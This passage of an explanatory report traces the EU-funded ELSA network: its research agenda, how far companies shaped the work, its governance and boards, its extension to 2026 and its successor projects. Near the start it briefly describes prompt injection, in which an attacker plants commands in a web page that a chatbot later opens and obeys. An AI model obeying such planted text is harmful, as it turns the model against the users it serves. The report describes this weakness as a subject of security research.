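The editors combined the three reports, set out an approach common to all three groups, which includes threat modelling, and added a chapter on large language models, a subject outside the six use cases. Much of that chapter draws on weaknesses that Fritz, Holz and others had found in these models. A chatbot cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the text it is reading, so an attacker can plant commands in a web page that the chatbot will later open. ELSA had applied for its grant before ChatGPT came out, and the agenda let it take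 up the subject without changing its work packages. ELSA later added a language model challenge to its benchmarks.

ELSA (2023) promised in the published record of its agenda that the Executive Board and three advisory committees would constantly update it. No second version seems to have appeared. ELSA was still describing "ongoing refinements" in early 2024, and in April 2026 Angelov showed a slide that listed the agenda as "to be updated 2025". ELSA may have kept revising it internally, but the public version dates from the first year of a four-year project. Its chapter on language models discusses GPT-4 and Bing Chat, which were several generations old by 2026.

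### How far companies shaped the work

Companies mainly influenced which problems ELSA worked on. The six use cases matched their businesses, and the early requirements analysis let them tell the method groups what they needed. They also lent expertise and equipment. For example, PAL Robotics supplied its TIAGo robot for experiments with KTH and for testing AI methods in real settings.

Companies had less influence on the research agenda, where none of the twelve contributors is listed under a company. Two people from industry contributed to WP3's report: Vincent Poulain d'Andecy of Yooz and Patrick Pérez, who led Valeo's AI laboratory. In the documents case, two of the dataset's fourteen authors and two of the competition's sixteen organisers were Yooz staff. Both papers credit much of the work jointly, so Yooz's share of the work may have been larger than its share of the names, for instance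 if its staff explained how companies handle invoices in practice.

In some cases, the company and academic leads were also less separate than they appear in the table. In cybersecurity, Biggio had ties to both leads, CINI and Pluribus One, and he also led the robustness theme, which included that use case. These connections probably made cooperation easy, but they make the cybersecurity case poor evidence that ELSA brought together companies and researchers who would otherwise not have met.

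ELSA's agenda argues in its closing pages that strong public funding for academic research is needed to balance industry's huge investments, and that AI should benefit everyone and not just "narrow industrial interests". A network with that view would probably let companies suggest problems and academics choose the methods, which is roughly what happened in the documents case.

### Publications and work across institutions

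ELSA's members published more than 120 open-access papers in the first 18 months. In April 2026, Angelov put the total at more than 200, with 80% in leading journals and conferences. At the early pace, the total would have been nearly 300 by then. Either output slowed or Angelov was using an older count. The latter is quite possible, since another of his slides had an out-of-date line about the agenda.

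Neither figure measures how many papers were written because of ELSA. Professors with several grants often credit more than one on the same paper, and many of these groups would have published on robustness or privacy anyway.

The documents case and the research agenda, which show ELSA's structure most clearly, both involved more than one institution. Ordinary papers varied more. Angelov's slides include six as examples of work across topics, and some of these were also collaborations between institutions. One, on explanations that come with a robustness guarantee, was a collaboration between Fritz at CISPA and Bernt Schiele at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, though both institutes are in Saarbrücken and Fritz used to work at the Max Planck Institute. Another describes a contest on attacking and defending language models and has authors from ETH Zurich, CISPA and elsewhere. A third,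 on drawing sound conclusions from synthetic data, came entirely from Honkela's group in Helsinki.

Lancaster's work on deepfakes followed a similar pattern to the Helsinki paper. Aghasanli, Kangin and Angelov presented it at a workshop in 2023. It combined WP3's interest in explainable models with the subject of the multimedia case. Modena and Leonardo led that case, but all three authors were from Lancaster.

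## Who decides: the coordinator, the boards and the Commission

The European Commission decided how long ELSA ran and how much EU money it received. Within those limits, the partners governed themselves through a General Assembly, an Executive Board and three advisory boards, while CISPA managed the grant as coordinator. How they divided the decisions is only partly public. ELSA named its boards and described some of its management to the Commission, but it does not appear to have published its consortium agreement, the private contract in which the partners of an EU project settle who votes on what. The last column of the table therefore gives the rules that projects like ELSA usually agree on, which may differ from ELSA's own.

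| Body | What ELSA and its partners have made public | What such projects usually agree |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | CISPA held the role, and its team organised the 2025 assembly | Deals with the Commission, checks that partners meet their obligations, prepares and chairs the General Assembly |
| General Assembly | Met every year from 2023 to 2026, for three days each time | Has the final say within the consortium |
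| Executive Board | Battista Biggio was a member; the board met the advisory boards on demand | Supervises the project and answers to the General Assembly |
| Scientific, Industrial and Ethics Boards | Existed by February 2024 and helped to refine the research agenda | Not among the standard governing bodies |

### What the coordinator could and could not do

ELSA's signed grant agreement, the only binding version, is not public, but the coordinator's duties come from Article 7, a standard article in the European Commission's *General Model Grant Agreement* (2020), a template for Horizon Europe contracts. According to EMDESK's *Horizon Europe Grant Agreement*, a guide for project managers, the coordinator is the Commission's central contact and represents the other partners. It asks them for their reports and other documents, reviews these, and sends them to the Commission. When the Commission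 pays, the coordinator must pass on the other beneficiaries' shares "without unjustified delay". It also signs any later change to the agreement on their behalf.

Nothing in that list lets a coordinator choose another partner's research topics, cut its budget or expel it. CISPA did not even have EU payments to pass on to ELSA's seven British and Swiss partners.

CISPA probably had more influence than these duties suggest. *Common use of Coordinator Clause in Contracts*, a page in Law Insider's online collection of contract clauses, describes a typical consortium agreement in which the coordinator also prepares the General Assembly's agenda, proposes decisions and chairs the meeting. If ELSA adopted similar terms, CISPA, which had 46% of the EU money, also decided what came up for discussion.

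According to ELSA's first report to the Commission, which covers the 18 months to February 2024 and is available on CORDIS, its managers met regularly and used an "ELSA Dashboard" to track the budget and monitor activities. ELSA did not say who could see the dashboard, but with 19 organisations drawing on the EU grant, it would have shown early on which were behind with their work or spending.

### The rules between the partners

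Most EU research projects must have a consortium agreement, as Luxinnovation's *DESCA Model Grant Agreement published* explains, but the Commission does not endorse any particular text. Many consortia start from a model called DESCA, which BayFOR's *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026) calls the de facto standard in EU-funded projects.

DESCA (2024) offers two governance structures. Small and medium-sized projects need only a General Assembly, while large ones also have an Executive Board. ELSA had both bodies, so it probably used the version for large projects. CISPA belongs to the Helmholtz Association, which coordinated DESCA's development with Fraunhofer, another large German research organisation.

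In the agreements behind Law Insider's *Common use of General structure Clause in Contracts*, the General Assembly is the "ultimate decision-making body". The Executive Board supervises the work and is accountable to the assembly. Partners can change such clauses before they sign, though, and several important points about ELSA are not public:

- how many votes each member had, and what majority a decision needed
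- whether the British and Swiss partners could vote on the EU budget
- whether the members who joined in 2025 could vote at all
- who chaired the Executive Board, and whether the General Assembly ever overruled it.

### The Executive Board and its advisers

Biggio is the only Executive Board member ELSA is known to have named. ELSA (2025) gave him that title in an April social media post about one of his papers. His university did not sign the grant agreement, so board members did not have to work for an institution that had signed it.

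The board's other members were most likely Fritz, Angelov, Honkela and Karatzas, who edited the research agenda with Biggio, but this is a guess. Between them, the five covered the coordination, the three research themes and, probably, the use cases. Work package leaders would be a natural choice for the board of a research project, but they would largely be supervising their own work. ELSA credits the five only as editors, and the board may have had other members, for instance from the companies.

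By February 2024 ELSA had set up its Ethics, Industrial and Scientific Boards, and the Executive Board met them "on demand", which probably means there was no fixed timetable. It is less clear who could call a meeting. If only the Executive Board could, an ethics adviser with a concern had to wait for an invitation. The advisers would have been a more useful check if they could call meetings too. ELSA does not seem to have published the three boards' members or any advice they gave.

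The advisers' only publicly reported task was to help refine the research agenda. No revised edition seems to have followed, so it is hard to tell from outside what difference they made, though they may have been more useful in private.

Separate juries, and apparently not these boards, chose the winners of the two industry calls.

### From a partners' meeting to a public event

ELSA publicly called its yearly three-day meeting the General Assembly. CISPA's articles about these meetings cover research talks, posters and prizes, but no votes. The partners may have conducted formal business in a closed session, or online at other times of the year.

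All 26 founding members had met once before the first assembly. Jahke (2022), in *ELSA network celebrates official launch in Barcelona*, reports that they spent three days in October 2022 getting to know one another, discussing the plan for the next three years and defining the six use cases in a workshop.

They met again in Sestri Levante from 25 to 27 September 2023 for the first General Assembly, to present their results and plan the network's future. According to Jahke, the first day had a project update, a review of the results so far and a poster session. On the second day, Biggio held a workshop on robustness, covering recent work from Cagliari, Oxford, CISPA and Genoa. On the third day, Honkela led a workshop on privacy when several parties train a model together. Much of that discussion concerned foundation models such as GPT-4. Jahke mentions no workshop on human oversight, ELSA's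 third theme.

Honkela's workshop gives some idea of how ELSA's research changed direction. By February 2024 WP2 had made privacy in foundation models one of its themes, and nobody reported a vote. The work package leaders could probably adjust their own programmes and inform the others, as in most academic collaborations. At the second assembly, in the Lake District in September 2024, Angelov told CISPA that the wider use of large language models and the EU AI Act were "not entirely foreseeable" when the partners conceived ELSA, and that adapting to them had been exciting.

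ELSA invited a wider range of guests to the next two assemblies. Five start-ups came to the Lake District, where an independent jury also gave poster prizes to three doctoral students. CISPA's coordination team moved the third assembly, in June 2025, to Brussels, at the office that represents the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia to the EU. ELLIS's *ELSA General Assembly* lists ELLIS members, other Networks of Excellence, industry representatives and EU policymakers as expected guests, along with ELSA's own partners. The second day was mostly about industry, and the speakers included the winners of the second call.

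The final General Assembly was planned for 5 to 7 May 2026 at CISPA in Saarbrücken. ELLIS's *Final ELSA General Assembly* invited the same groups as the year before. Researchers could submit posters and apply for travel money. Start-ups and small companies could submit a one-page summary, pitch their product to the network and compete for a "Newcomer" or "Rising Star" award. Neither ELLIS nor CISPA appears to have published a report afterwards, so it is unclear how many people came, who won the awards or whether the partners decided anything about what would follow ELSA.

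By 2026, the General Assembly that governed the consortium was probably quite separate from the event of the same name, and it may always have been. The event had open registration and a start-up competition, which made it a poor place to vote on a budget.

### The extra year

Adding a fourth year is the clearest example of a decision the partners could not make themselves. In their first report to the Commission, they wrote that the network "should be extended by at least one additional year". They cited ELSA's momentum and its usefulness to policymakers, and offered to act as a European think tank and to work with the EU AI Office, which the Commission was then setting up.

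ELSA (2025) announced the answer on Bluesky on 17 June 2025, the opening day of the Brussels assembly, with less than eleven weeks left on the original grant. The new end date was 31 August 2026, exactly the minimum the partners had asked for. Fritz and his team may have known earlier, but for most of the third year an outsider would have expected ELSA to end in August 2025.

The extension probably brought no additional money. Engel mentions no sum in CISPA's announcement, and the University of Cagliari lists the original EU contribution next to the new end date. Lancaster University's *Lancaster research benefits from extension to European AI centre of excellence* refers to "the extension of ELSA's funding", but only to introduce a remark by Fritz, and it gives no amount. This suggests a no-cost extension, in which a consortium gets more time to spend the same grant. The EU money would then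 have averaged about €1.9 million a year over four years, compared with €2.5 million a year over three.

Such an extension helps only if there is money left. ELSA evidently had some, since it was still inviting applications for travel funding in April 2026. A partner that had spent its share on schedule would have had little in the fourth year beyond the right to keep using ELSA's name, but how much each partner had left is not public.

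Lancaster's money, by contrast, came from Britain. The university gives a funding total for its work in the first three years but not for the fourth. Angelov nevertheless expected the work on human oversight to continue and to move "from research labs to innovation" through ELSA's network of small companies.

The Commission's reasons are harder to establish, because the published explanations come from organisations that benefited from the decision. Lancaster calls it partly a reaction to the need for more research on foundation models, to the AI Act and to other rapid developments. Engel emphasises ELSA's results. By June 2025, more than 220 papers had acknowledged ELSA, 22 of them from Lancaster, and six ELSA innovations had appeared on the Innovation Radar, an EU platform for promising results from funded research. The paper count suggests that the figure of more than 200 in Angelov's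 April 2026 slides was out of date.

ELSA's researchers had also become useful to the Commission as advisers. Angelov lists a talk and a panel at AI Office workshops on the risks of general-purpose models, and an expert study on how to implement Article 50 of the AI Act, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content. If the extension was free, the Commission could keep access to this expertise for another year by moving the project's end date.

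The Commission funded ELSA, decided whether it could continue, and was one of the main audiences for its advice. That gave researchers a reason to avoid embarrassing the Commission, for example by calling one of its rules unworkable. There is no sign that anyone in ELSA held back, and most of them were professors with permanent jobs and other grants, which gave them some independence. But a consortium that wants to be a think tank on EU policy would be freer if its lifespan did not depend on the institution that makes much of that policy.

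Once the partners had the year, they seem to have been fairly free to decide how to use it. They admitted new members, continued the research and benchmarks, and organised the last assembly.

### What continued after August 2026

ELSA started a committee that belongs to ELLIS and does not depend on ELSA's grant. In its first report to the Commission, ELSA said it had started an "ELLIS Lighthouse Committee", and in April 2026 Angelov described CISPA as the committee's coordinator. ELLIS's *Organisation*, as it stood in November 2025, lists a Lighthouse Coordination Committee under Fritz within the part of ELLIS responsible for research programmes. Miriam Schwartz, who according to ELLIS also works at CISPA, was its coordinator. The committee's job is presumably to keep the large EU projects that grew out of ELLIS, such as ELSA, ELIAS and ELLIOT, from duplicating one another. ELLIS has not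 said whether the committee can make decisions or only coordinates.

Other ELSA contributors also had influence in ELLIS. Tatiana Tommasi, who contributed to ELSA's robustness report, was the director responsible for ELLIS membership, and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, who contributed to the privacy report, was in charge of selecting fellows. Now that ELSA's grant has ended, its former partners can keep shaping the wider network through these positions.

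In his April 2026 slides, Angelov also listed four projects and applications as part of ELSA's "bootstrapping effect", meaning that ELSA had helped them get started.

| Project or application | Status in April 2026 | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIOT, on large open AI models | Under way, with 30 partners in 12 countries | Due to run until June 2029 |
| ELLE, an application to the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme, which funds researchers' training and careers | In negotiations | Unclear |
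| An application to a 2025 Horizon Europe call on digital and emerging technologies | Under review | Unclear |
| A project for the German research ministry | In preparation | Almost certainly ELSIS, which has funding and is hiring |

ELSIS is ELSA's real successor. ELLIOT is far larger than ELSA was and has a different subject, so it continues some of ELSA's relationships more than its work.

It also changes who decides. ELSA's EU money went to organisations in six countries. ELSIS is funded nationally, by the German research ministry, and CISPA describes the other institutions in it as "associated". The ministry may be paying mainly for work in Germany. If so, most partners abroad would have no budget of their own and therefore little bargaining power.

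The two job adverts for ELSIS suggest that CISPA will take on work that ELSA had spread over several countries. CISPA's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Research Landscape Mapping* will coordinate collaboration across all three research programmes, whose counterparts in ELSA had leaders in Cagliari, Helsinki and Lancaster. The same postdoc will look after the benchmarks, work that the Computer Vision Center near Barcelona probably led in ELSA. The Spanish team may still run the servers, and professors elsewhere may still lead the programmes, but the paid responsibility for coordination will be in St. Ingbert.

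The second postdoc will write a new Strategic Research Agenda. ELSA tried to update its own, and in July 2025 it sought researchers' views in a five-minute online survey, but no new edition appeared. CISPA wants a first version of the new agenda by the project's twelfth month and an updated one every year after that, based on consultations with universities, companies, public authorities and civil society groups. The postdoc must also write at least four policy papers and two forecasting reports. ELSA left its agenda to a board and three committees of busy people, so a full-time author is a sensible change, even though it means one CISPA employee will write the first draft of the network's priorities.

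Some activities had moved to CISPA even before the grant ended. Angelov listed a European hackathon championship in AI and cybersecurity among ELSA's plans. *Team from Sweden Takes the Title* (Koltermann, 2026) describes the championship's final that July as a CISPA event and doesn't mention ELSA. About 300 students and young researchers took part in the competition, which began with qualifying rounds in six cities. One task was to reconstruct data from collaborative learning, a problem close to WP2's. QuantPi, a winner of ELSA's first industry call, sponsored a prize.

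Nobody seems to have announced who now looks after ELSA's website, which holds its courses, software lists and record of events. CISPA is the obvious candidate, but neither of its adverts lists the website among the new postdocs' tasks.
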